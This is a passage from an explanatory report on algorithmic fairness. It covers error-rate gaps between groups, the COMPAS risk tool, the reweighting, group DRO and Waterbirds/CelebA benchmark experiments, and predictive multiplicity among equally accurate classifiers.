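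The total in the identity can also be small when a gap is large, for two reasons that both matter for small groups. First, the weights include the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when two groups are equally represented and about 0.01 when one group supplies 1% of the cases. A given TPR gap therefore counts about 25 times less toward the total when one group has only 1% of the positives. Second, the terms have signs and can cancel. Classifier 2 in the earlier three-classifier example has a budget of exactly zero because the base rates are equal, yet its TPR is 47 points lower in B than in A. Elzayn and Goldin point out that such offsets are arithmetic and do not imply that the gaps are ethically acceptable, and that a regulator who cares about the largest single gap can target it directly.

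They tested the identity on COMPAS and three other standard data sets, which cover income, credit and bank marketing. As they gave four types of model more features, squared error fell and the measured total fell with it, close to the predicted line. The split between the terms shifted, and some terms changed sign. They then applied methods from two software toolkits designed to make models fairer. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and they also tended to raise squared error and therefore the total. When the researchers penalized imbalance among the positives in the COMPAS data, imbalance among the negatives grew until it reversed direction. In some of the other data sets both imbalances shrank together, so a trade-off between TPR and FPR gaps is not inevitable.

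### Gaps learned from lopsided training data

The results so far apply to any classifier, however someone built it. Ma and colleagues ask how training itself produces a TPR gap. They study the most accurate rule that ignores group membership, which flags a case when its log-odds of being positive are at least zero (a probability of one half). The log-odds have two parts:

log-odds for features x = log(overall odds of a positive) + log(how much more common x is among positives than among negatives).

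Both parts depend on the mix of people in the training data. Ma and colleagues compare the actual mix with an ideal mix without one source of imbalance, and measure how far the boundary between "flag" and "don't flag" moves.

**Unequal base rates.** Let group B have the lower base rate. The ideal mix adds positives from B until the two base rates match. For a person with features x, the log-odds then rise by

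log(1 + (OR − 1) × b(x)),

where OR is the odds of being positive in A divided by the odds in B, and b(x) is B's share of the positives who have those features. With base rates of 20% and 10%, OR is 2.25. If all the positives with certain features belong to B, balancing multiplies their odds by 2.25. A case that would be at exactly 50% after balancing is at only 31% in the original data, so the rule leaves it unflagged. If half of the positives with those features belong to B, the corresponding figure is 38%, and if none do, balancing changes nothing. The boundary learned from the original data is therefore stricter, and it is strictest where the positives are mostly from B.

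**Unequal group sizes.** When the groups differ in size, the ideal mix gives them equal weight without changing the makeup of either group. More weight on B raises the log-odds wherever a member of B is more likely to be positive than a member of A with the same features, and lowers them where the reverse is true. Suppose that 70% of the people in B with certain symptoms are sick, compared with 35% in A, and that the symptoms are equally common in both groups. If B makes up 10% of the data, 38.5% of everyone with the symptoms is sick, so the rule does not flag them and misses every sick member of B who has them. If B makes up half of the data, 52.5% are sick and the rule flags them all.

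Ma and colleagues prove a minimum size for the TPR gap in each case. For unequal base rates it grows with the difference between the base rates. For unequal group sizes it grows at least in proportion to A's excess over half of the data, as long as the other quantities in the formula stay away from zero. The theorems need several assumptions:

- Group B must have more than its overall share of the positives who fall just short of the boundary.
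- Enough positives must lie close to the boundary for a shift to affect them.
- Balancing must not overshoot, so B's TPR must still be no higher than A's afterwards.
- For unequal group sizes, members of B just short of the boundary must be more likely to be positive than members of A with the same features. A lower base rate in B works against this.

The theorems depend heavily on the assumption about who falls just short of the boundary, which comes close to assuming that a stricter rule will hurt B more. They are best read as showing how large the damage is when the assumption holds. They also describe the ideal rule for each mix of data. For a classifier trained on a finite sample, the guaranteed gap is smaller by an error term. Part of that term shrinks as the sample grows, but the rest remains if the model cannot represent the true probabilities.

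Giving all four cells equal weight does not guarantee equal TPRs, because it changes how much each cell counts but not the people in it. If the positives of A and B have different features, any single boundary may catch a larger share of A's positives than of B's. The classifier trained on the original mix may also remain more accurate on the original population, since its boundary was fitted to that mix.

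Unequal base rates contribute to both learned and forced gaps. In the training data, they move the decision boundary, an effect that reweighting can change. In the population where the classifier is used, they fix the relationship between TPR, FPR and precision, which no change to the training data can alter.

### The risk-distribution objection

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of a bad or discriminatory classifier. Error rates average over everyone in a class, including people whose risk is far from the threshold, so they depend on how risk is spread within each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

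The effect can be large. Suppose a tool measures each person's true risk exactly, that this risk is either 10% or 60%, and that the tool flags everyone above 50%. Each group has 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 10% risk | 500 | 900 |
| People at 60% risk | 500 | 100 |
| Expected positives | 350 | 150 |
| TPR | 86% | 40% |
| FPR | 31% | 5% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

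The tool treats people with the same risk identically, and its scores are as good as the available information allows, yet its TPR is 46 points higher in A than in B. To give B the same TPR with the same information, the tool would have to flag about 686 of the 900 people at 10% risk, about 617 of whom would be false alarms. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that equalizing error rates often means treating low-risk members of one group as high-risk, or high-risk members of another as low-risk, which can harm people in every group. They prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible, using group membership where it helps, and then apply one threshold to everybody.

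An injustice can even improve a group's error rates. Camp, adapting an example from Corbett-Davies and Goel, imagines a county where police start arresting many more black residents for minor offences. In the table, adding 1,000 people at 10% risk to group A lowers its FPR from 31% to 13%, although the tool treats everyone already in the group the same as before.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, extend the objection to performance measures in general. They ask what the best possible model would do if groups differed in each of several ways. None of the differences they studied guarantees equal average performance across groups, even for the best possible model. For a model that does not use group membership, the simple cases are as follows:

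| How the groups differ | Does the best model have equal TPRs and FPRs? | What accounts for a performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Different features, but the same risk for the same features | Not guaranteed | The mix of features |
| Same features, but different risk for the same features | Not guaranteed | Neither features nor class alone |
| Different base rates, but the same features within each class | Yes | The mix of classes |
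| Same base rates, but different features within a class | Not guaranteed | Neither features nor class alone |

Gaps can appear even when base rates are equal. The last row, for example, might describe a disease that is equally common in men and women but causes different symptoms in each. In the third row, the TPR and FPR are the same in both groups because the disease looks the same in both, and the unequal base rates make precision differ. If the model also uses group membership, as Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend where it helps, the TPR and FPR may no longer be equal across groups.

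Pfohl and colleagues propose a check to supplement ordinary group-by-group results. The evaluator reweights the whole population until its mix of features, classes or scores matches that of one group, then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population and on the group. If the two results agree, the difference in mix accounts for the gap. They tried this on US census survey data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. When the model predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000, differences in features accounted for much of the gaps. When it predicted who has public health insurance, differences in features generally did not account for them, and adding race or ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group.

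### Replies to the objection

The objection is correct about the arithmetic, but how much it excuses depends on whether the scores reflect people's true risks, which can't be determined from the scores alone. Suppose the tool in the last example lacked the one test result that separates low-risk from high-risk members of B. It would give all 1,000 members a score of 15%, which is perfectly calibrated, and flag none of them. B's TPR would be zero because of the missing information. Corbett-Davies and Goel call calibration a weak guarantee because a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood can have calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy people from a minority group. They also warn that a feature may predict well in one group and badly in another.

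Pfohl and colleagues' check has a similar limit, as they acknowledge. If two groups differ only in their features, even a very poor model that ignores group membership passes the check for features. The check therefore cannot distinguish a gap that even the best model would have from one that a better model would remove. Ma and colleagues' mechanisms produce gaps that a different mix of training data would reduce, and these can look just like gaps that come from the distribution of risk.

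Recorded outcomes may also be wrong. COMPAS is judged on whether police caught a defendant reoffending, and Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch one group's offenders more often, policing causes part of the difference in recorded base rates, and therefore part of the error-rate gap that appears to be forced. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this can inflate risk estimates for minorities. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where researchers believe the problem is smaller.

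An unavoidable gap can still do harm. Chouldechova considered a rule that gives everyone labelled high-risk a longer sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, one group's average sentence then exceeds the other's by the difference between the longer and shorter sentences times the gap in FPR. In the COMPAS data, the most obvious differences between defendants, including their prior records, explain only part of the gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge. This does not refute the objection, since risk may differ in ways those variables miss. Camp, whose theorems strengthen the objection, warns against using them as a reason to skip checks for harm across groups.

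The objection is also weaker when comparing two classifiers. The distribution of risk explains why one classifier may have different error rates in groups A and B. But when two classifiers are tested on the same people, the base rates and true risks are the same for both. If one finds 70% of the sick people in B and the other finds 25%, the difference has to come from the information each classifier uses, what it learned from its training data, or where its threshold lies.

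## Training experiments

A training experiment changes one factor that might make two classifiers differ, such as the training method, and holds the rest fixed. Such experiments have produced many pairs of classifiers with almost the same overall accuracy but very different error rates in a small cell.

### Reweighting simulated patients

Reweighting is a common way to make a classifier fairer without changing any labels. Before training, the developer gives each example a weight that depends on its group and class, and the learning method counts heavier examples for more. The standard weights, which Kamiran and Calders proposed in 2012, are

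weight = (group's share of all people × class's share of all people) / share of people who are in both.

A group's positives get a weight above 1 if positives are rarer in that group than in the whole population, and below 1 if they are more common. In the weighted data, every group has the same base rate.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested reweighting on simulated patients, so they knew that every label was correct. Each simulated population had 10,000 people in two groups. Each person had three features unrelated to group, and the chance of being positive depended on those features and on the group. Group B always had a base rate of 10%. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the population and had a base rate of 7%, 10% or 13.5%. The researchers ran each of these six conditions 3,000 times, with a new simulated population each time. In each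 run, they trained six kinds of classifier on 7,000 people, with and without reweighting, and tested them on the other 3,000 at a threshold of 0.5.

Reweighting did the most damage when group A was the minority and had the higher base rate. These are the results for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of a positive:

| | Without reweighting | With reweighting |
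|---|---|---|
| FNR in A (20% of people, base rate 13.5%) | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| FNR in B (80% of people, base rate 10%) | about 41% | about 39% |
| Share of A that the classifier flags | 12.6% | 11.1% |
| Share of B that the classifier flags | 8.5% | 9.0% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every condition. In this one, the FNR gap between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three quarters of the reduction came from a rise in A's FNR. Ionescu and colleagues estimate that this rise caused 82 additional missed cases per 10,000 members of A.

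Accuracy hardly moved in A because reweighting added misses but removed almost as many false alarms. Per 10,000 members of A, the reweighted classifier flags 154 fewer people, of whom about 82 are sick and 72 are healthy. A therefore has 82 more misses and 72 fewer false alarms, a net increase of 10 errors. This lowers accuracy within A by 0.1 points and reduces overall accuracy by 0.02 points, before counting the change in B. In a population of 10,000, with 270 sick people in A and 800 in B, reweighting adds about 16 misses in A and removes about 17 in B. The total number of missed cases stays almost the same, but more of them are in the smaller group.

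The pattern held for all six classifiers. The multilayer perceptron in this table is a small neural network, and the random forest and gradient boosting each combine many decision trees. The figures are changes in FNR, in percentage points:

| Classifier | Higher base rate, minority | Higher base rate, equal size | Higher base rate, majority | Lower base rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +6.1 | +3.6 | +2.0 | −11.2 |
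| Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients | +6.2 | +3.7 | +2.1 | −11.5 |
| Multilayer perceptron | +5.8 | +3.5 | +1.9 | −10.9 |
| Random forest | +5.0 | +3.2 | +1.4 | −7.5 |
| Decision tree | +4.5 | +4.4 | +2.3 | −4.3 |
| Gradient boosting | +3.9 | +2.7 | +1.4 | −5.4 |

The last column shows the case reweighting is meant for, a minority with a lower base rate, and there the reweighted models find many more of the group's positives. The oddest result came from the decision tree when A was the minority with the higher base rate. The unweighted tree had almost no FNR gap (0.3 points), and reweighting created one of 4.3 points to A's disadvantage.

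### The log-odds shift

For a logistic regression that knows each person's group, reweighting adds a constant to the log-odds of everyone in the group:

shift = log-odds of the overall base rate − log-odds of the group's base rate.

In the example above, the overall base rate is 0.2 × 13.5% + 0.8 × 10% = 10.7%. The log-odds are −2.12 for 10.7%, −1.86 for 13.5% and −2.20 for 10%. Reweighting therefore shifts the log-odds of everyone in group A by −0.26 and of everyone in group B by +0.08, which multiplies their odds by 0.77 and 1.08 respectively. Before reweighting, the classifier flagged anyone whose risk was at least 50%. Afterwards, it flags members of A whose risk is at least 57% and members of B whose risk is at least 48%.

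The smaller group shifts further because the overall base rate is an average weighted by group size, so it is close to the larger group's rate. The group with the higher base rate shifted by −0.26 when it was the minority, −0.16 to −0.18 when the groups were equal in size, and −0.07 when it was the majority. The rise in FNR was also largest when this group was the minority and smallest when it was the majority.

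With equal group sizes, the FNR rose by 5.3 points when B had the higher base rate and by 3.6 points when A did, although the shifts were nearly the same size. More of B's positives lay close to the threshold, so a shift of about the same size misclassified more of them.

Everyone whose result changes in A has a risk between 50% and 57%. For a person with a 53% risk, flagging is right 53% of the time and not flagging is right 47% of the time. Each changed decision therefore lowers accuracy very little, even though slightly more than half of the people who lose their flag are sick.

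Whether the change is harmful depends on the labels. Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression as an example. If it is more common in a minority group and doctors record it accurately, reweighting makes the classifier miss more of that group's cases. If the group is screened less, its cases are under-recorded and it appears to have a lower base rate, so reweighting raises its predicted risk and may correct an error. The simulations cover only accurate labels and one threshold. Their features are unrelated to group, so the classifiers could tell the groups apart only because group membership was an input. Many hospitals now leave race out of such models, and the effect could differ there.

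### Waterbirds and CelebA

Other experiments study spurious correlations. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all training examples and ignores cells. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a classifier will tend to rely on an attribute that usually goes along with the class and is easier to learn than the class itself. One of its examples is a set of pneumonia classifiers that relied on metal tokens in the X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease.

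Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to reproduce this problem. They counted seabirds (such as gulls and albatrosses) and waterfowl (such as mallards) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The backgrounds are photographs of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training images, 95% of the birds appear on their usual background, compared with half in the test images.

Bird type and background give four cells. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which uses the data set to try out a licensing scheme for AI, gives their shares of the training images:

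| Cell | Share of training images | Result of a rule that looks only at the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | right |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | right |
| Landbird on water | 4% | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | wrong |

The background rule uses no information about the bird, but it is 95% accurate on images that resemble the training set. It misclassifies every landbird over water and every waterbird over land.

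CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifier has to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the attribute is sex. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists the size of each training group: 71,629 dark-haired women, 66,874 dark-haired men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. About 24% of the women are blond and 2% of the men. This pattern occurs naturally in the photographs, so it combines a spurious cue with a real difference in base rates, and the test photographs share it.

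### Training for the worst cell

Sagawa and colleagues tested their training method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), on both data sets. It minimizes the highest loss in any cell, where the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. The algorithm gives each cell a weight. After each batch of images, it raises the weights of cells with a high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and updates the network using the weighted loss. A cell with a high loss therefore has more influence on training until its loss falls. The developer has to know the cell of each training image, but the finished network doesn't need that information.

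At standard settings this made no difference on CelebA, where both networks were 41.1% accurate in the worst cell. Both had learned the training set almost perfectly, including the rare cells, so the worst training loss was already close to zero and group DRO had nothing left to correct. The errors appeared only on new images. The researchers then stopped the networks from memorizing, either with a strong penalty on large network weights or by ending training early:

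| | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst cell, ordinary | Worst cell, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

In both Waterbirds rows, the two networks' average accuracies differ by at most a point, but their accuracies in the worst cell differ by more than 60 points. The averages again weight each cell by its share of the training data, so waterbirds on land have little effect on them. On CelebA, improving worst-cell accuracy lowered average accuracy by two to three points, and it can also lower precision.

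A simpler method is to show the network equal numbers of images from each cell. After tuning, this method and group DRO both had an average accuracy of 92.9% on CelebA, but their worst-cell accuracies were 83.3% and 88.9%, respectively. Each worst-cell figure is uncertain by two to three points, so this difference is less certain than the ones in the table.

### Newer figures and the spread between runs

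Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, give a more recent comparison on Waterbirds, with the standard deviation between repeated runs. Four of their eleven methods have almost the same average accuracy, and none of the four needs to know the cell of each training image:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
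|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.7% ± 1.0 | 64.9% ± 1.5 |
| CVaR DRO | 90.7% ± 0.7 | 73.1% ± 7.1 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 91.0% ± 0.5 | 86.5% ± 5.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 89.5% ± 0.5 | 86.4% ± 1.0 |

CVaR DRO trains on the fraction of examples with the highest loss, whatever cell they come from. Correct-n-Contrast and Just Train Twice first train an ordinary network, use it to find the images that break the usual pattern, and then train a second network with more emphasis on those images.

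Ordinary training and CVaR DRO have the same average accuracy, but CVaR DRO is 8 points better in the worst cell. That difference is only slightly larger than the standard deviation across CVaR DRO runs, so an unlucky run could be no better than an ordinary network. The 22-point lead of Correct-n-Contrast is much less likely to be due to chance. Rerunning CVaR DRO typically changed average accuracy by less than a point but worst-cell accuracy by about 7 points, so two networks trained the same way can differ noticeably in a small cell.

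The same methods do much worse when the rare cells are missing. In a variant of the data set, every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land. Ordinary training then reaches 46.4% accuracy in the worst cell. Group DRO reaches 56.5%, because it has no examples from the missing cells to give weight to. Information from outside the training set can close the gap that weighting leaves. Liu and colleagues reached 79.7% by using a general-purpose model trained on captioned images. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports a way of pre-training such models that keeps the worst cell above 90% even in this variant.

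Absolute figures vary a lot between teams. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, compared their own worst-group accuracies with published ones:

| Method | Waterbirds, their runs | Waterbirds, published | CelebA, their runs | CelebA, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.0% | 72.6% | 41.6% | 47.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.4% | 91.4% | 75.7% | 88.9% |
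| Last-layer retraining on balanced cells | 81.2% | 92.9% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

These experiments used a different test set and retrained only the last layer of a network that had deliberately been trained in a simple way, so lower figures do not mean that the published ones are wrong. Ordinary training comes last in every column, which is the result that matters for comparing equally accurate classifiers. How far behind it falls depends heavily on the set-up.

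### Doubts about the benchmarks

If these benchmarks measured a general ability to avoid spurious correlations, they should rank methods alike. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that they often don't. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They proposed three tests for a valid benchmark:

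- Ordinary training must do clearly worse in some cells than in others.
- Different methods must get different scores.
- The benchmark must agree most with other benchmarks that are hard for the same reason.

To apply the last test, they measured how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They divided the probability that a reweighted model gives to the correct answers in the worst cell by the probability that an ordinary model gives them, and called the logarithm of the result K. K is high when discouraging the shortcut helps a lot.

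ImageNetBG, a benchmark of objects on altered backgrounds, failed all three tests, and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs that Sagawa and colleagues also used, failed the last one. Waterbirds and CelebA did well on all three. Their K values are 1.32 and 2.39, compared with −0.47 for NICO++, which suggests that NICO++ is hard for some other reason. Waterbirds therefore remains a reasonable test of spurious correlations, but a method's success on it does not show that the method will help with every gap between groups. Bell and colleagues also argue that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because its binary "gender" label, which an outside annotator assigned, reinforces views that could harm non-binary people.

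The Waterbirds dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) measured the effect of this error in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. Group DRO's worst-cell accuracy was 90.6% with the original labels and 94.1% with corrected ones. The five methods that use cell labels score between 89.2% and 90.8% on the original labels, so correcting the labels changes accuracy more than switching among those methods. However, the 3.5-point difference is too small to explain a gap of 20 points or more between ordinary and robust training.

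There is also some evidence that researchers have tuned their methods to this data set. Liu and colleagues trained and tested an ordinary network on the birds alone, with the backgrounds removed, and it reached 85.6% in the worst cell. That should be close to a ceiling, since no background was left to mislead the network, yet several methods score higher on the full images. Liu and colleagues suggest that these methods overfit the benchmark. But waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images, so a method that rebalances the classes could beat an ordinary network without overfitting. Comparisons between papers are also uncertain. *SAGE* (2026), for example, takes its rivals' results from their original publications, and two of those results have no reported spread between runs.

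A more serious weakness appears when the people in the minority cell change. Jo and colleagues retrained several methods on a version of CelebA in which the blond men in the training set never wear glasses and those in the test set always do:

| Method | Average, original | Average, changed | Worst cell, original | Worst cell, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 92.6% | 92.4% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
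| Last-layer retraining on balanced cells | 90.6% | 90.5% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| Progressive data expansion | 92.0% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Their own method | 92.7% | 91.3% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

Progressive data expansion starts with a balanced set of images and adds the rest in stages. Average accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.4 points for the three existing methods, but their accuracy in the worst cell fell by around 30 points. The experiment does not isolate one cause, because training and test images both changed and blond men with glasses may be harder to classify. But a cell with 1,387 training images may represent only some of the people who belong to it, and a method that is accurate for people like those in the training images can still fail for others in the cell.

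### Predicting accuracy in a small group

Average accuracy can be some guide to accuracy on small groups. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six image data sets, varying the network type, training length and settings. They plotted each model's accuracy on the majority group against its accuracy on the minority group. The points lay close to a single curve, which the researchers call a "moon shape".

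The shape of the curve relating majority accuracy to minority accuracy depends on the data. In the three data sets without a spurious correlation, models that did better on the majority also tended to do better on the minority. In the other three, including Waterbirds, the curve bends much more sharply. Along part of it, models that are more accurate on the majority are consistently less accurate on the minority, so a developer who picks the more accurate of two models there picks the worse one for the minority. Further along, the two accuracies rise together.

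To test whether the correlation causes the bend, Liang and colleagues trained models on 10,000 images to distinguish things that fly (birds and planes) from things on land (cars and horses). They kept the number of images in each class fixed, along with the totals of 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals, and varied only how strongly being a vehicle correlated with one of the classes. The curve bent more as this correlation grew stronger.

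Tight curves can be consistent with the pairs of networks that have the same average accuracy but differ by 20 or 60 points in the worst cell. Almost all the models on these curves were trained on the same data to minimize average error, while the tied pairs mostly differ in objective. The curve also held for group DRO and two other robust methods on the one data set where the researchers checked, but this doesn't show that every method shares the same curve on every data set. For a developer who tries many settings of ordinary training, average accuracy is therefore a fair predictor of accuracy in a small group, unless there is a spurious correlation. It is a poor predictor when comparing models trained with different methods.

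### Cause and practice

Because researchers control the training, these experiments can identify causes that audits of finished products cannot. They show that group error rates depend on the training objective, the strength of spurious correlations, and the make-up of the training set. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compares ways of choosing a small subset of Waterbirds to train on. A random subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, and a subset with a better mix of groups (combinations of bird type and background) gave 63.7%. With that same mix, choosing difficult images gave 52.2% and choosing easy ones gave 64.0%, so which images are chosen from each group can matter as much as how many.

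The threshold affects error rates across groups separately from training. Octadion and colleagues had their classifiers return a set of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. With a single threshold, the sets from one ordinary network contained the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Giving each cell its own threshold, with no retraining, raised the figure for the worst cell by up to 34.5 percentage points. With separate thresholds, the choice of training method changed that figure by at most 2.4 points.

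The experiments cannot establish how large such gaps are in ordinary use, because the people who built these data sets made the correlations strong and knew in advance which groups would have high error rates. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticizes the benchmarks in general for covering narrow tasks with known groups. Developers of the robust methods also had data that a company might lack. Sagawa and colleagues tuned theirs on a set of images that split each type of bird evenly between backgrounds, and they expect tuning to be harder and noisier on a set as skewed as the training data.

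Some evidence comes from models that never trained on Waterbirds. *SpurLens* (2025) asked general-purpose models that handle both text and images whether a picture contained a waterbird. All of them did markedly worse when the background did not match the bird. The pasted images look unnatural, though, and that alone may confuse the models.

Real gaps between groups may also have little to do with spurious correlations. Bell and colleagues studied Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, grouped by region. Image classifiers are known to do worse on it outside the West. Dollar Street had a low K. Bell and colleagues used three rules to choose a training method for it, and the chosen methods scored 58.7%, 58.8% and 59.3% in the worst region.

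## Comparing many equally accurate models

Training the same kind of network twice on the same data usually produces two different classifiers. A number called the random seed determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. There is rarely a good reason to prefer one seed to another. Developers also choose a learning rate, a set of features and a way of splitting the data, sometimes out of habit. Many of these choices barely change overall accuracy but change which cases the classifier gets wrong, so a small group's error rates can shift even when nobody has tried to change them.

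### The set of equally good models

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define the set of models that compete with a baseline classifier h₀, usually the most accurate one of its kind. For a tolerance ε, the set contains every classifier h of that kind with

error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε.

Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, use the name "Rashomon set", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Their definition is broader. Two models belong to the same set if they are within a tolerance of each other on every measure the developer has chosen, regardless of their data or design. The three invented classifiers with 570 errors each belong to one set if accuracy is the only measure, but no two of them belong to the same set if their TPRs in group B must also be within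 10 points.

Marx and colleagues give a small example in which the tolerance is zero. It has 100 cases with two yes-or-no features, 25 for each combination, and a case is positive if it has exactly one of the features. No linear classifier (one that adds up weighted features) can get all four combinations right, but four different ones get three right, so each is 75% accurate. If the first feature indicates membership in group B, each combination contains either all the positives or all the negatives in one group. One classifier then misses every positive in A, another misses every positive in B, a third flags every negative in A, and the last flags every negative in B.

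How far can two models in the set disagree? With two classes, they cannot both be right about a case on which they disagree, so every disagreement is an error by one of them. The share of cases on which a model disagrees with the baseline is therefore at most

2 × error(h₀) + ε.

If the baseline model has a 5% error rate, a model within one percentage point of it can disagree with it on at most 11% of cases, which is enough to cover every member of a small subgroup. If the baseline error rate is 33%, the limit is 67%. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found a linear classifier that was 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for over 17% of defendants. For 44% of defendants, the prediction depended on which of the models within 1% of the best accuracy was used. These figures count changed predictions, whose effects on a group's error rates can cancel out,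 so they do not show how much those rates change.

### Sixty-five face classifiers

Ganesh (2023), in *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, trained 65 networks to predict gender from the face photographs in UTKFace, which are labeled with perceived gender, race and age. Ganesh varied the seed, learning rate, batch size, type of network and other settings, but trained every network on the same 80% of the images and tested it on the other 20%. Overall accuracy ranged from 92.05% to 93.17%, while accuracy for older Asian people ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%.

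The percentages suggest that the group has 52 or 104 images, because they exactly match 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52, or 92 and 102 out of 104. Counts from other researchers fit either size. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) reports 23,705 images, with 4,741 in a 20% test set. *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) reports 3,434 images of Asian people, and *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) reports 2,738 of people over 60. If Asian people were as common among the older faces as in the whole collection, the test set would have about 79 older Asian faces.

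If the group has 52 images, the best network gets five more faces right than the worst. This is the strongest evidence of a real difference between them if those five are the only images on which just one of the two is right. Even then, if the two networks were equally good for older Asian people in general, the same network would be right on all five 6% of the time. That figure is for two networks picked in advance, and a gap this large is more likely to arise by chance between the best and worst of 65. With 104 images the gap would be ten faces, which is much harder to attribute to chance for a pair picked in advance, though these two would still be the extremes of 65.

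The overall range allows another check. Suppose that differences in training flip the networks' answers at random, with every image equally likely to flip. The net number of flips then grows with the square root of the number of images, so the range in percentage points should be

range in a group = overall range / √(group's share of the test images).

The last row of the table below comes from Ganesh's second experiment, which used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images of animals and vehicles. In five of its ten classes, 5% of the images were grey and the rest were in colour. The group in this row is those grey images. The overall range in that experiment was 1.63 points.

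| Group | Share of test images | Range expected from random flips | Observed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 14.5% | 2.9 points | 3.2 points |
| Older Asian people, if 52 images | 1.1% | 10.7 points | 9.6 points |
| Older Asian people, if 104 images | 2.2% | 7.6 points | 9.6 points |
| Grey images in colour classes | 2.5% | 10.3 points | 11.2 points |

Random flips could account for most or all of the range in every row. The calculation is rough, because some settings are probably better than others overall and some groups' images may flip more easily. But Ganesh also found that changing the seed affected group accuracy more than changing any setting did, which supports the same conclusion.

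Ganesh calls the variation in fairness alarmingly high. Changing the seed does change which older Asian faces a network gets wrong, but the study is weak evidence that the network that scored 98.08% would do better than the one that scored 88.46% on a new set of older Asian faces.

### Resampling the COMPAS data

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, varied the training data instead of the seed. For each of ten random splits of the COMPAS data into training and test defendants, they drew 101 new training sets at random from the training defendants and trained a model on each. The models' total error was similar, but their error rates for white and non-white defendants varied widely, with gaps in both directions. Averaged over all the models, the gaps were small, and they concluded that the average of these unfair models is "essentially fair".

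That conclusion depends on how they calculated the rates. They define the FPR and FNR in the usual way, but in their results the two rates add up to the group's total error. This can happen only if both are shares of the whole group, and not of its actual negatives and positives. The usual rates can be recovered from their figures, because a group's base rate equals the share flagged, minus the false positives, plus the false negatives. For logistic regression the averages are:

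| | Non-white defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| False positives, as a share of the whole group | 14.7% | 12.6% |
| False negatives, as a share of the whole group | 18.3% | 20.7% |
| Base rate | 49% | 39% |
| FPR | 29% | 21% |
| FNR | 37% | 53% |

By the usual definitions, the average model is far from equalized odds, with gaps of 8 points in the FPR and 16 in the FNR. The gaps run in the direction Camp's result predicts for the group with the higher base rate, and averaging over training samples does not remove them. Some of the other reported gaps also differ from those the usual definitions give. In New York mortgage data split by race, the reported FPR gap for logistic regression is 0.2 points, but the usual calculation gives about 16.

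The finding that individual models vary holds up better. The next table compares two random forests that Cooper and colleagues trained on different resamples and tested on the same defendants. The group rates are approximate because they are calculated from the average base rates.

| | Forest 1 | Forest 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| FPR, non-white defendants | 34% | 28% |
| FPR, white defendants | 26% | 29% |
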